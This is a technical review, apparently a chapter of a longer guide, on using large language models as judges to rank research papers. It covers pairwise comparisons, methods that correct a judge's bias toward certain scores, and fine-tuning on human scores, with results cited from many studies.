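With token probabilities, it is better to combine the two orders before choosing a winner. Suppose a judge gives paper A a 0.90 probability of being better when A comes first, and paper B a 0.60 probability when B comes first. Counting votes gives a tie, but A's average probability is (0.90 + 0.40)/2 = 0.65, so A is ahead. In a test by Wang and colleagues on Llama 3.1 8B, with written reasoning and ties allowed, combining the probabilities first raised accuracy from 56.7% to 73.1%.

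In the same study, the better method also depended on the model's size. GPT-4o was more accurate when it compared two answers directly (90.5%) than when it scored them separately (88.0%), but the smaller models often did better with separate scores. On one dataset, Prometheus 2 7B, a model trained as a judge, was right only 33.4% of the time when it compared answers without writing anything first, and 75.4% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning.

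A judge can also contradict itself by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. No set of quality scores can reproduce such a cycle. With one comparison per pair, each paper has one win and one loss, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found these cycles in LLM judges' preferences between chatbots. The cycles affect rankings most when every chatbot is compared with the same opponent, because the ranking then depends on which opponent the user chose. Comparing all the chatbots with each other and fitting a Bradley–Terry model made the rankings more robust.

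### Pairwise rankings of research papers

Zhang and colleagues compared their pairwise ranking with ordinary LLM ratings from 1 to 10, most of which were 6 or 7. They used each method to select as many ICLR 2024 papers as the conference had accepted and then counted the citations:

| How the papers were selected | Average citations |
|---|---|
| At random | 8.56 |
| LLM ratings | 11.41 |
| Pairwise, with the same mix of research areas as the conference | 18.97 |
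| The conference's decisions | 19.36 |
| Pairwise | 20.00 |

The pairwise method did much better than ratings, but the test favoured it because each paper took part in more than 800 comparisons and got only one final rating, based on three LLM reviews. Zhang and colleagues did not test averages of many ratings or expected ratings, which would also have broken most of the ties.

Citations are a doubtful measure of quality as well. The pairwise method chose more papers from prominent institutions than the conference did. Ten institutions accounted for 37.2% of its top selections, compared with 26.7% of the conference's. It also tended to choose papers on less novel topics. Both tendencies could raise the citation counts of its selections even if the research were no better.

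The pairwise method agreed modestly with the human decisions, selecting 41.0% of the papers that the conference had accepted. Zhang and colleagues compare this with an experiment at NeurIPS 2021, where a second committee accepted 48% of the first committee's choices. But the conference accepted 31% of submissions, so a random selection of the same size would have included about 31% of the accepted papers. The method accepted 12% of learning theory papers, where the conference accepted 50%, and 56% of robotics papers, where the conference accepted 32%. So comparing papers directly doesn't remove the differences between fields that affect LLM ratings.

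Zheng and colleagues tested the same pairwise method on ICLR 2025 papers, alongside two systems that review papers one at a time. They ran all three with models from OpenAI, Google and Zhipu, a Chinese company, and measured rank correlations with the average human ratings:

| Method | OpenAI | Google | Zhipu |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, separate scores | 0.311 | 0.166 | 0.303 |
| AgentReview, separate scores | 0.050 | 0.107 | 0.264 |
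| Pairwise comparison | 0.264 | 0.235 | 0.302 |

Pairwise comparison avoided the worst results but did not produce the best one. Zheng and colleagues also raised a 7-billion-parameter model's rank correlation from 0.084 to 0.409 by training it to compare papers. A 14-billion-parameter model trained to score papers separately reached 0.401, so comparison had almost no advantage for the ranking as a whole. Comparison was far better at the top of the ranking, with 0.708 against 0.148 on a measure of precision among the 20 highest-ranked papers.

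Epstein and colleagues propose using their ranking, though imperfect, to decide which submissions get an extra human reviewer, without showing it to the people who make the decisions. Of the 30% of papers closest to the predicted acceptance threshold, 41% were also among the 30% closest to the threshold in the human ranking, compared with 30% for a random selection.

In a smaller test with 100 papers, full texts were better than abstracts for identifying borderline papers. When the borderline group was 20% of the papers, its overlap with the human group was about 40% using full texts and 30% using abstracts. The difference is only two papers, so it is weak evidence against the earlier finding that full texts add little.

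Because full texts cost more to process, Epstein and colleagues suggest comparing abstracts first and using full texts only near the threshold. A department choosing 25 of its 100 articles could similarly rank them all by averaged scores or token probabilities, then directly compare those in places 11 to 40. These 30 articles form 435 pairs, which would take 870 requests if each pair is presented in both orders. Human readers may still need to decide the last few places, because Epstein and colleagues found the model better at identifying the top papers than at separating those near the threshold.

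## Correcting for a model's preference for certain numbers

Expected scores and averages break most ties, but they don't remove a model's preference for certain numbers. A judge that favours 3 regardless of the paper will pull every paper's expected score towards 3, some further than others. A user can try to correct this by rescaling the finished scores, which can't alter the ranking, or by changing the probabilities behind them, which can.

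### Rescaling finished scores

Like the linear rescaling discussed earlier, a curved function can't reorder papers or break ties as long as it always turns higher scores into higher results, so Spearman's coefficient stays the same. One such function stretches the scores until their histogram matches that of the human scores.

Rescaling can still improve decisions that depend on a fixed threshold. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, had GPT-4o mini rate 11,513 submissions to ICLR 2025 from 1 to 10, using only titles and abstracts. Reviewers had given 59.5% of the submissions an average below 6, but the model put only 0.5% of those papers below 6. They then moved the model's threshold so that it also rejected 59.5%. Cohen's kappa, on which 0 means chance agreement, rose from 0.004 to 0.112, while the rank correlation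 stayed at 0.204.

A kappa of 0.112 is still poor. With these proportions, it means about 57% of decisions matched the reviewers' scores, while rejecting every paper would have matched 59.5%. Huang and Zhou also needed to know the true share of weak papers, which a conference would have to guess. In their smaller sample of 232 papers, 87 shared the model's highest score, so no threshold could have picked out the best 20.

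Moving the threshold also reversed a comparison between methods. With a fixed threshold of 6, a ranking built from pairwise comparisons had a kappa of 0.076 and seemed far better than separate ratings. When each method's threshold was set to reject 59.5% of the papers, separate ratings had the higher kappa, 0.112 against 0.079, and needed about a quarter as many requests. The ranking's earlier advantage came mostly from where its scores fell relative to the threshold rather than from a better ordering of the papers.

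More flexible functions can't change the order of the scores either. Morandi (2026), in *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulated a judge whose scores were too high and had a curved relationship to the reference scores, then fitted a straight line and a small neural network to pairs of judge and reference scores. With 100 pairs, the line reproduced the spread of the reference scores better. With 1,500, the network had a mean absolute error of 0.320, compared with 0.359 for the line, and it raised Pearson's correlation from 0.896 to 0.922 by straightening the curve. The network keeps the scores in order because it moves them along paths that can't cross.

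Matching the two histograms also keeps the items in order. Morandi warns that it could turn a high judge score into a low corrected one, but this can't happen relative to other items. The drawback of matching is that it increases a weak judge's squared error, as does any rescaling to the full human spread.

### Changing the probabilities

Suppose that a model's preference, whatever the paper, is 0.7 for 3 and 0.1 each for 1, 2 and 4. Correcting a paper's score distribution means dividing the probability of each score by the preference for that score, then dividing the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. Paper D below has a probability of 0.85 for 3 and 0.15 for 4. Dividing by the preferences gives 0.85/0.7 = 1.21 and 0.15/0.1 = 1.5, which add up to 2.71, so the corrected probability of 4 is 1.5/2.71 = 0.55.

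| Paper | 2* | 3* | 4* | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, before | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 3.20 |
| D, before | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 | 3.15 |
| C, after | 0.36 | 0.03 | 0.60 | 3.24 |
| D, after | 0 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 3.55 |

The correction moves paper D above paper C, which rescaling the expected scores could not do. The model tends to put a high probability on 3 whatever the paper, so the 0.85 it gives to 3 for D isn't much evidence that D deserves a 3*. It put little probability on 3 for C, so the correction hardly changes C's expected score.

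The division follows from Bayes' rule if the model interprets the paper correctly and only its idea of how common each score is, $p(s)$, is wrong. Replacing $p(s)$ with the true frequencies $q(s)$ gives

$$q(s\mid x)\propto\frac{q(s)}{p(s)}\,p(s\mid x)$$

where $x$ is the paper. If the user takes all scores to be equally common, $q(s)$ is constant and the correction is the simple division above.

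Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Calibration for In-context Learning*, found support for this assumption in film reviews. They gave GPT-2 XL, a small raw model, four labelled examples and varied their mix and order. The model's probabilities ranked a positive review above a negative one more than 95% of the time on average, but the labels it chose were much less accurate and changed with the examples, because the threshold between positive and negative was wrong.

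With only two labels, however, the correction multiplies the odds by the same number for every text, so it can't change the ranking. Gains in accuracy on positive-or-negative tasks therefore don't show that correcting probabilities would rank papers better. The correction also can't change the ranking if a badly collapsed judge puts each paper's probability on only 3* and one neighbouring score. Papers with some probability on 4* stay above papers with some on 2*, and the order within each group stays the same. The correction can reorder papers only if some of them have probability on at least three scores.

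The main difficulty is estimating the preference. The methods below do this in different ways:

| Method | What stands for the preference | What the user needs |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | The model's answer to an empty input | Token probabilities |
| Distribution calibration | How often the model gives each score | Repeated answers and a histogram of human scores |
| Contrastive decoding | A smaller model's answer to the same text | Two related open models and some human scores |
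| Random-number correction | The model's choice of random numbers | Token probabilities and some human scores |

### Empty inputs

For contextual calibration, Zhao and colleagues replaced the text in the usual prompt with "N/A", an empty string and a placeholder that some models use for a hidden word, and averaged the three sets of probabilities. If $p_{\text{empty}}(s)$ is the average for score $s$, the corrected probability is

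$$\tilde p(s\mid x)\propto\frac{p(s\mid x)}{p_{\text{empty}}(s)}$$

The correction requires no human scores and only a few extra requests. With one film-review prompt, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, so the correction made positive answers less likely for every review. When the largest GPT-3 sorted news into four topics without examples, the correction raised its accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. On the 14-topic task where one example had hurt the smaller GPT-3, the correction raised that model's accuracy from 25.9% to 61.6%.

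The choice of empty input affected accuracy. On the news task, accuracy in one version of the test was 48.5% without correction, 57.3% with "abc" as the empty input, and 66.5% with the average of three inputs. Jiang and colleagues object that nobody has shown such strings are neutral, and that models rarely see them in training.

An article with no content shows no originality, significance or rigour, so a sensible judge would give it 1* rather than treat every score as equally likely. Suppose the model gives this empty article a probability of 0.91 for 1* and 0.03 for each other score. Dividing a real article's probabilities by these numbers makes 1* about 30 times less likely relative to the other scores but doesn't change the balance between 2*, 3* and 4*. The model would still prefer 3* and would be even less likely to give 1*.

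Contextual calibration also did poorly in a recent test on ordered labels. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-8B sort reviews and tweets into categories such as "very negative" to "very positive", with five examples of each category in the prompt. Calibration lowered accuracy by 2.9 percentage points and the rank correlation by 0.014. It also raised by 3.3 points the share of answers that changed when the numbering of the categories was reversed. The balanced examples may have left less bias to correct than a prompt without examples would have.

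Contextual calibration can also inflate the probability of scores that take several tokens, such as 10 or 2.7, because it divides by their probability after an empty input, which can be tiny. *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2025) reports this problem with category names of different lengths. On a measure that gives each label equal weight, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 54.2 out of 100 without correction and 15.4 with contextual calibration. Taking the $n$th root of the probability of each $n$-token label before dividing raised the average to 63.5.

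But only one of the eight datasets, a five-level rating of film reviews, had ordered labels. The improved method scored 38.2 on that dataset, lower than the 42.3 without correction. Single-token scores avoid the length problem.

### Matching the human histogram

Jiang and colleagues estimated $p(s)$ by having the model write 100 texts of the kind it was supposed to classify and averaging the probability it gave each label across them. They assumed all labels were equally common. When they tried to estimate the true frequencies without human labels, the estimates were so unstable that the results were worse than with no correction.

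Sato and colleagues took the true frequencies from human scores instead. They had already collected up to ten usable answers for each translation or grammar correction, so they weighted these answers and did not need token probabilities:

$$\hat y=\sum_i w_i y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{q(y_i)/p(y_i)}{\sum_j q(y_j)/p(y_j)}$$

Here $y_i$ is the $i$th answer. They estimated $p$ by sampling 1,000 scores from the model, and $q$ by fitting a smooth curve, a beta distribution, to human scores.

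Suppose the model gives 3* to 90% of papers and 4* to 4%, while people give 3* to 52% and 4* to 28%. Each 3 then has a weight of 0.52/0.90, or 0.58, and each 4 has a weight of 0.28/0.04, or 7. A paper with ten 3s still scores exactly 3. If one of the ten answers is a 4 instead, the ordinary average is 3.1 and the corrected score is 3.57. Two 4s would raise the corrected score to 3.75. A single 4 given by chance can therefore raise a paper's corrected score by 0.57.

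The results for the tuned models were:

| Task and model | Kurtosis before | Kurtosis after | Correlation before | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation, Gemma 7B | 128.17 | 47.93 | 0.081 | 0.076 |
| Translation, Mistral 7B | 52.92 | 3.39 | 0.198 | 0.147 |
| Translation, Llama 3 8B | 21.05 | 11.89 | 0.347 | 0.380 |
| Translation, Qwen2 7B | 4.21 | 2.70 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Grammar, Gemma 7B | 1.03 | 2.09 | 0.428 | 0.430 |
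| Grammar, Mistral 7B | 8.49 | 0.11 | 0.250 | 0.297 |
| Grammar, Llama 3 8B | 3.51 | 0.99 | 0.180 | 0.021 |
| Grammar, Qwen2 7B | 2.20 | 8.16 | 0.369 | 0.353 |

Kurtosis fell in six of the eight cases, but the correlation with human scores rose in only three of those six. Mistral's translation scores lost nearly all their excess kurtosis, but their correlation with human scores fell by a quarter. Llama's grammar scores became much less bunched but almost unrelated to human scores. The test included more than 3,000 grammar corrections, so that drop in correlation is too large to be due to chance.

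Sato and colleagues suggest that calibration helps models that were already fairly accurate and harms the weaker ones. The translation results fit this, but on grammar, Qwen started with the second-highest correlation and got slightly worse, while Mistral started lower and improved.

In a later test on other tasks, described below, the method brought the models' score probabilities closer to the human scores but slightly lowered the average rank correlation on all four tasks. So a closer match to the human histogram is not evidence of a better ranking.

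### Higher temperature

Raising the temperature is simpler because it flattens every distribution, and we don't have to estimate the model's preference first. At a temperature of 2, the expected scores of papers C and D become 3.09 and 3.30, so this method also reverses their order.

In this case, the result agrees with the correction for number preference, but raising the temperature also flattens probabilities that are based on evidence. If a model gives 3* a high probability because the abstract clearly resembles 3* work, a higher temperature lowers that probability too. At very high temperatures, every paper's expected score approaches 2.5, the middle of the scale. The answers also vary more from run to run, so the user needs more of them for a stable average.

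Sato and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.4, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Higher temperatures reduced the kurtosis, especially for the models whose scores were most bunched. However, the correlation with human scores was highest at 1.0 for Gemma and at 0.7 for the other three models. They recommend the models' default temperatures when accuracy matters most. A user with token probabilities can try other temperatures on saved results without sending new requests.

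### Using a smaller model to cancel the preference

A model's favourite score can change when the numbers on the scale change. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had models rate the coherence of 1,600 news summaries on four five-point scales: 0–4, 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. An ideal judge would rank the summaries the same way on all four, but on the 2–6 scale the Llama models mostly answered 4 and two smaller Qwen models mostly answered 2.

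Because related models shared these habits, Fujinuma used a small model to correct a larger one. Contrastive decoding chooses the score with the highest value of

$$\log p_{\text{large}}(s\mid x)-\lambda\log p_{\text{small}}(s\mid x)$$

This is equivalent to dividing the large model's probability by the small model's probability raised to the power $\lambda$, which controls the strength of the correction. Fujinuma used human scores for a tenth of the articles to choose the settings. The rank correlations with human scores were:

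| Scale | Llama 3.1 8B | With Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 14B | With Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.384 | 0.363 | 0.452 | 0.458 |
| 1–5 | 0.309 | 0.390 | 0.468 | 0.470 |
| 2–6 | 0.257 | 0.337 | 0.313 | 0.426 |
| 3–7 | 0.426 | 0.408 | 0.336 | 0.398 |
| Average | 0.344 | 0.375 | 0.392 | 0.438 |

The correction made the results more consistent across scales, but choosing a good scale worked about as well. Llama's best result came from the 3–7 scale without correction. Qwen gained almost nothing from the correction on the ordinary 1–5 scale, and its large gains were on scales that few people would choose.

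The small model has to favor the same numbers as the larger one but be a poor judge of quality. Qwen2.5 3B's scores had almost no correlation with human scores, so dividing by its probabilities removed little useful information. When Fujinuma used the 7B model instead, which was a fairly good judge, the 14B model's correlation on the 1–5 scale fell from 0.470 to 0.282.

The study compared each large model's single most probable score before and after correction. Using expected scores instead might have provided some of the gain without a second model.

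### Asking for random numbers

*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation*, by Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn, uses the random-number test described earlier to correct scores. If a scale has $K$ scores and the model chooses score $s$ with probability $P_{\text{random}}(s)$ when asked for a random number, the correction is

$$B(s)=\log\frac{1}{K}-\log P_{\text{random}}(s)$$

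The method adds $\lambda B(s)$ to the logit of each score and then applies softmax. $B$ is negative for numbers the model outputs too often, so the correction makes them less likely. With $\lambda = 1$ and a temperature of 1, the correction is the same division used for papers C and D. In the task-conditioned version, the evaluation instructions come before the request for a random number.

Asato and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 14B, Gemma 2 9B, Prometheus 7B and Mistral 7B on four tasks. All the scores were expected scores, which makes this a fairer test than one based on modal scores. The average rank correlations across the five models were:

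| Task | No correction | Contextual calibration | Distribution calibration | Random numbers | Random numbers, task-conditioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of chatbot answers | 0.130 | 0.156 | 0.127 | 0.144 | 0.138 |
| Coherence of summaries | 0.344 | 0.368 | 0.322 | 0.350 | 0.380 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.619 | 0.681 | 0.610 | 0.650 | 0.715 |
| Relatedness of two sentences | 0.563 | 0.628 | 0.558 | 0.581 | 0.617 |

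The task-conditioned version did best on summaries and sentence similarity, and contextual calibration did best on the other two tasks. The largest gain was on sentence similarity, where the average correlation rose from 0.619 to 0.715, mostly because of Llama. Its correlation rose from 0.075 to 0.470, which was still the lowest of the five models. Correction made little difference to most of the other four, which averaged 0.755 without it, 0.773 with contextual calibration and 0.776 with the task-conditioned version.

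The chatbot answers are the most relevant case for research papers, because helpfulness, like research quality, is broad. Most of the models favoured 3 when scoring these answers but rarely chose it as a random number, so the correction made a score of 3 even more likely. If a judge gives most articles 3* mainly out of caution, the correction could also make 3* more likely in REF scoring.

The strength of the correction, $\lambda$, is also hard to set. Asato and colleagues chose $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1 using 208 to 1,500 human-scored items, depending on the task. When they allowed values up to 10, the average correlation for the task-conditioned method on summaries fell from 0.380 to 0.314, because the best value on the tuning items often did badly on the test items.

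### When the papers really are alike

All these corrections can do harm if the papers deserve similar scores. Suppose that 90 of 100 papers are 3* and ten are 4*, and that the judge has no number preference. Its average probabilities will be about 0.9 for 3* and 0.1 for 4*. If a user mistakes this for a bias and divides each paper's probabilities by these averages, a paper that the judge rightly favoured as 3*, with probabilities of 0.70 for 3* and 0.30 for 4*, would end up with a 0.79 probability of 4*.

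A historical histogram is a safer target than equal frequencies, but only if the new papers resemble the old ones. Suppose 28% of past articles got 4*, while one department now deserves it for 60% of its articles and another for 10%. Matching each department's scores to the historical histogram would give 4* to about 28% of the articles in both. The order within each department might stay the same, but the difference between the departments would disappear. Matching the scores of all departments together would avoid this, although it would still hide any rise or fall in overall quality.

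A judge's average answer to real papers reflects its preference for certain numbers, its caution and the quality of the papers, so the preference is hard to isolate. Empty inputs and random numbers remove the effect of the papers, but the model is then no longer judging research, which is the task where the preference matters. Reversing the scale, as suggested earlier, is a more direct check. If the most common grade has the same definition but a different number after the reversal, the model is probably favoring the definition, and dividing by a preference for the number is likely to make the scores worse.

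None of these tests of probability corrections used research papers. The only result here on research quality is Huang and Zhou's, and they moved a threshold without changing the ranking. On chatbot helpfulness, the best correction raised the average correlation by less than 0.03, so a department shouldn't expect much improvement.

Anyone who has saved the token probabilities can try the corrections with only a handful of extra requests, for the empty inputs or random numbers. A fair test compares the corrected scores with uncorrected expected scores on a pilot set like the one described earlier.

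## Training on a small set of human scores

The corrections described so far use human scores only to choose a setting or match a histogram. Someone with human scores for some papers can also train the judge on them, so that it learns what people rate highly. The risk is overfitting, in which the judge learns chance patterns in the training papers that don't hold for other papers. Letting the training adjust more numbers allows the judge to learn more, but also makes it easier to overfit.

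### From two fitted numbers to billions

| Method | What it fits | Numbers fitted | Can it reorder papers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaling line | A slope and a constant for the judge's score | 2 | No, if the slope is positive |
| Regression on outputs | A weight for each score or probability the judge gives | About 3 to 20 | Yes |
| Regression on internal representations | A weight for each number in the model's internal summary of the paper | Thousands | Yes |
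| Low-rank fine-tuning | Restricted changes to the model's own weights | Often millions | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | All the model's weights | Billions | Yes |

Even a straight line can overfit a small set of human scores. If a judge's true correlation with human scores is 0.2, the slope fitted to 20 papers will be negative about a fifth of the time, which would reverse the judge's ranking. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) reports fitting lines to small samples of human-scored items and testing them on the rest, 500 times. With fewer than about 40 items, the 95% interval for the improvement included zero. Putting the same items into the prompt as examples worked better. Morandi recommends starting with a line and moving to a more flexible method only if the line's errors show a pattern that justifies collecting more human scores.

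A regression on outputs can learn more, because it can treat different parts of the model's answer differently. The expected score on the REF scale is already a weighted sum of probabilities:

$$\text{expected score} = 3 - 2p(1^*) - p(2^*) + p(4^*)$$

A regression replaces these fixed weights with ones fitted to the human scores. If a model's leaning towards 2* reliably indicates a weak paper but its leaning towards 4* is a poor guide to quality, the regression can give 2* more weight. It can also combine scores from several prompts, or separate scores for originality, significance and rigour.

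In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025), a logistic regression on judges' score probabilities consistently beat the raw judgments on accuracy, calibration error and cross-entropy. But all three measures can improve without a better ranking, for example when the only change is that a judge's scores are no longer too high. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) used a regression for a related task, estimating other models' accuracy from LLM judges' verdicts. The regression did worse than the alternatives when it had no human-annotated datasets to learn from, but better than all of them once it had two.

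A regression fitted to $n$ papers will, on average, seem to explain a share $k/(n-1)$ of the variance even if its $k$ inputs have nothing to do with quality. With 51 papers, five useless inputs will seem to explain 10% of the variance, equivalent to a correlation of 0.32, and 25 will seem to explain 50%, equivalent to a correlation of 0.71.

Adding useless inputs to a regression makes its predictions on new papers worse. Suppose a regression is trained on 40 papers with one input, an expected score whose true correlation with the human scores is 0.4. Its squared error on new papers should be about 14% lower than that of a constant prediction, which gives every paper the same score. With four useless inputs added, the advantage shrinks to 3%, and with nine, the regression's error is 14% higher than the constant prediction's.

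Regression on internal representations takes this much further. As a language model reads a paper, it turns the text into long lists of numbers, often several thousand for each token. The user takes one such list, $\Phi(x)$, and fits

$$\hat y = b + w^\top\Phi(x)$$

If $w$ has more weights than there are papers, the regression can reproduce any set of human scores exactly, even random ones. Users therefore add a penalty that keeps the weights small, and choose its strength by testing the regression on papers left out of the fit.

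The representation may also not contain the needed information in a simple form. In *Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2025), Lukasik, Meng and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small older language model, to predict how similar people found two sentences. When they trained only the part that turned the representation into a score, the rank correlation was 0.55 or 0.74, depending on the representation. Training the whole model raised it to 0.92. They had 4,887 training pairs, far more than the number of scored papers most departments have.

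Fine-tuning changes the model itself. The low-rank version, known as LoRA, keeps the original weights and adds a correction to some of the large tables that hold them. It builds each correction by multiplying two thin tables, which together have far fewer entries than the original. For example, a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million entries, but if one thin table has eight columns and the other has eight rows, LoRA fits only 65,536 numbers. It can still overfit, because a model has many such tables.

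Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, so the model can memorise a small training set. The usual safeguard is to stop training early. Lukasik and colleagues trained one family of models for 200,000 steps of 16 examples each, enough to go through 10,000 product reviews 320 times, and kept the version that did best on 1,500 other reviews. Someone with only 200 scored papers has to split them between training and this second set.

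### What cross-entropy rewards

Standard fine-tuning teaches the model to put a high probability on the correct token. If the human score is $y^*$, the loss, called cross-entropy, is

$$-\ln p(y^*\mid x)$$

Only the probability of the correct score appears in this formula. Chiang, Lee and Lukasik (2025) point out in *TRACT* that when the right answer is 1, the loss penalises probability on 5 as much as probability on 2. Suppose people gave a paper 4*. One model puts 0.5 on 4* and 0.5 on 3*, and another puts 0.5 on 4* and 0.5 on 1*. Both have a loss of 0.69, but their expected scores are 3.5 and 2.5.

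Cross-entropy also rewards a model for learning how common each score is, which doesn't help it rank papers. Suppose people gave 2* to 20% of papers, 3* to 50% and 4* to 30%. A collapsed judge gives every paper the same probabilities: 0.04 for 2*, 0.95 for 3* and 0.01 for 4*. Its average loss is 2.05. If training teaches it only the human frequencies, it gives every paper 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30, and the loss halves to 1.03. The judge still can't distinguish between papers, and every paper's modal score is still 3*.

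If the model then learned to predict human scores with a correlation of 0.4, the loss would fall by only about another 0.1. So a falling training loss is poor evidence that the model is learning to judge research.

### Training the expected score

Regression-aware fine-tuning (RAFT), the method that Lukasik and colleagues proposed, uses the squared error of the expected score instead:

$$\left(y^* - \sum_s s\,p(s\mid x)\right)^2$$

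A small error now produces a smaller loss than a large one. For the paper with a human score of 4*, the two models above have losses of 0.25 and 2.25. The human score can also be a fraction, such as 3.5 when two assessors gave 3* and 4*.

The collapsed judge's expected score is 2.97 for every paper, while the human average is 3.10. Learning the right average would lower its mean squared error by only 0.017, from 0.507 to 0.490. Learning to predict the human scores with a correlation of 0.4 would lower it by a further 0.078. Most of the available improvement therefore comes from telling papers apart, although a model that learns no useful signal will still predict the average for every paper.

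A small change to the formula would bring the collapse back. Instead of calculating the expected score first, one could take the squared error of each possible score and average those errors:

$$\sum_s p(s\mid x)\,(y^*-s)^2$$

Lukasik and colleagues prove that this version of the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the score nearest the average human score for such texts. If similar papers average 3.3, the model learns to put all its probability on 3. In the earlier example of the cautious judge, 91% of articles would get a 3* with certainty. In a test on sentence similarity, a model trained with this version had a root mean squared error of 0.98, compared with 0.40 for RAFT.

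RAFT's advantage over cross-entropy was large for product reviews and smaller for sentence similarity. The root mean squared errors for two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 were:

| Task | Training examples | Model | Cross-entropy | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of product reviews | 10,000 | 2B | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| | | 9B | 0.78 | 0.45 |
| Sentence similarity | 4,887 | 2B | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| | | 9B | 0.58 | 0.51 |
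| Sentence similarity | 1,000 | 2B | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| | | 9B | 0.57 | 0.56 |

With 1,000 examples, the choice of loss hardly mattered. Most of the benefit came from training with any loss, since the untrained models had errors of at least 1.1 on sentence similarity. But people agree fairly well about whether two sentences mean the same thing, and a trained model can reach a rank correlation of 0.93 with their scores. Training on 1,000 examples may not help as much with judging research quality.

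After training with RAFT, the expected score is meaningful, but the individual probabilities may no longer show how likely each score is. This is because many different probability distributions have the same expected score, and the loss doesn't distinguish between them. When Lukasik and colleagues reversed the meanings of the digits, or replaced them with the letters a to e, the errors barely changed.

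### Regression-aware training for LLM judges

Chiang and colleagues applied the idea to judges that explain their scores. They used low-rank fine-tuning on about 100,000 examples, for which GPT-4 wrote both the texts and the scores. Their method, TRACT, has two stages. The model first learns from GPT-4's explanations and scores. It then writes its own explanations for the training texts, and a fresh copy of the original model learns from those explanations, paired with GPT-4's scores.

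The second stage is needed because of a kind of overfitting. After the first stage, the model's error on the training texts was 0.12 when it was given GPT-4's explanations, but 0.63 when it used its own. The scores may have been largely evident from GPT-4's explanations. After the second stage, the error was 0.45 with either the explanations used in training or new ones.

On four sets of chatbot answers, Mistral 7B reached an average Pearson correlation of 0.650 with TRACT, compared with 0.557 with ordinary fine-tuning with explanations. When the model learned from its own explanations with cross-entropy, its stated scores had a correlation of 0.521. Expected scores computed from the same model's probabilities reached 0.617, and regression-aware training raised this to 0.650. About three quarters of the gain from 0.521 to 0.650 therefore came from using expected scores, which requires no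 change to the training.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *REAL*, went a step further with reinforcement learning. The model writes several explanations for each text, and the training reinforces the ones that lead to an expected score close to the target. The same 100,000 examples served as training data. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlations were:

| Test set | Untrained, expected score | RAFT | REAL |
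|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback Bench (same kind of data as the training set) | 0.708 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| FLASK | 0.604 | 0.529 | 0.586 |
| Vicuna Bench | 0.574 | 0.520 | 0.607 |
| MT Bench | 0.468 | 0.596 | 0.691 |

RAFT and REAL both helped a great deal on data like the training set. On the other three sets, RAFT averaged 0.548 and the untrained model 0.549, so training on 100,000 examples with RAFT brought no overall gain there. REAL averaged 0.628, although it too ranked the FLASK answers slightly worse than the untrained model did. RAFT helped the smaller Qwen3-8B more, raising its average on the same three sets from 0.433 to 0.530.

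A judge trained on one department's scores could likewise do well on that department's papers but no better than before on anyone else's. None of these experiments used research papers, and their training scores came from a model, so the experiments don't show how well the methods would work with a few hundred scores from people who disagree.

### Fine-tuning on biomedical articles

The largest direct tests on journal articles come from one team. According to Thelwall and Mohammadi, the team's pilot study, *Leveraging large language models for post-publication peer review* (2025), compared Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3 and ChatGPT-4o mini on 15,000 biomedical articles in three quality classes. It tried fine-tuning and prompts with five examples from each class, but reported a poor result, a Cohen's kappa of 0.059. If the three classes were equally common, about 37% of the answers were right, compared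 with 33% for guessing.

The follow-up by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, *Large language models for post-publication research evaluation* (2026), used H1 Connect, a service on which experts recommend biomedical articles. In the easier of two tasks, models had to separate articles with at least three recommendations from articles in the same journal issues with none. Always answering "recommended" would have been right 53.3% of the time. GPT-4o mini was right 64.6% of the time before fine-tuning and 84.0% after fine-tuning on 7,625 articles. The best result from prompting was 71.9%, for GPT-5.

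The harder task resembles REF scoring. Each of the 15,000 articles had one recommendation, in which an expert had rated it good, very good or exceptional, and the researchers took 5,000 articles at each level. They trained on 12,000 and tested on 3,000, using titles and abstracts. The prompts with examples contained six rated articles. Fixed examples were the same for every test article and random ones were drawn separately for each, with two from each level in both cases. Similar examples were the six training articles closest in meaning to the test article, whatever their ratings. The shares of correct ratings were:

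| Model | No examples | Fixed examples | Random examples | Similar examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.9% | 32.5% | 32.6% | 35.1% | – |
| Qwen3-235B | 34.0% | 39.0% | 37.4% | 36.8% | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.3% | 33.2% | 34.7% | 37.5% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5 | 38.8% | 40.7% | 39.9% | 40.2% | – |
| BioBERT | – | – | – | – | 46.0% |

No method, including fine-tuning, reached 50%. The best result corresponds to a kappa of about 0.19, roughly three times the pilot's figure but still low. BioBERT, a small model from 2019 trained on biomedical text, did about as well as the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini. Their scores differed by 0.3 points, which could easily be chance on 3,000 articles.

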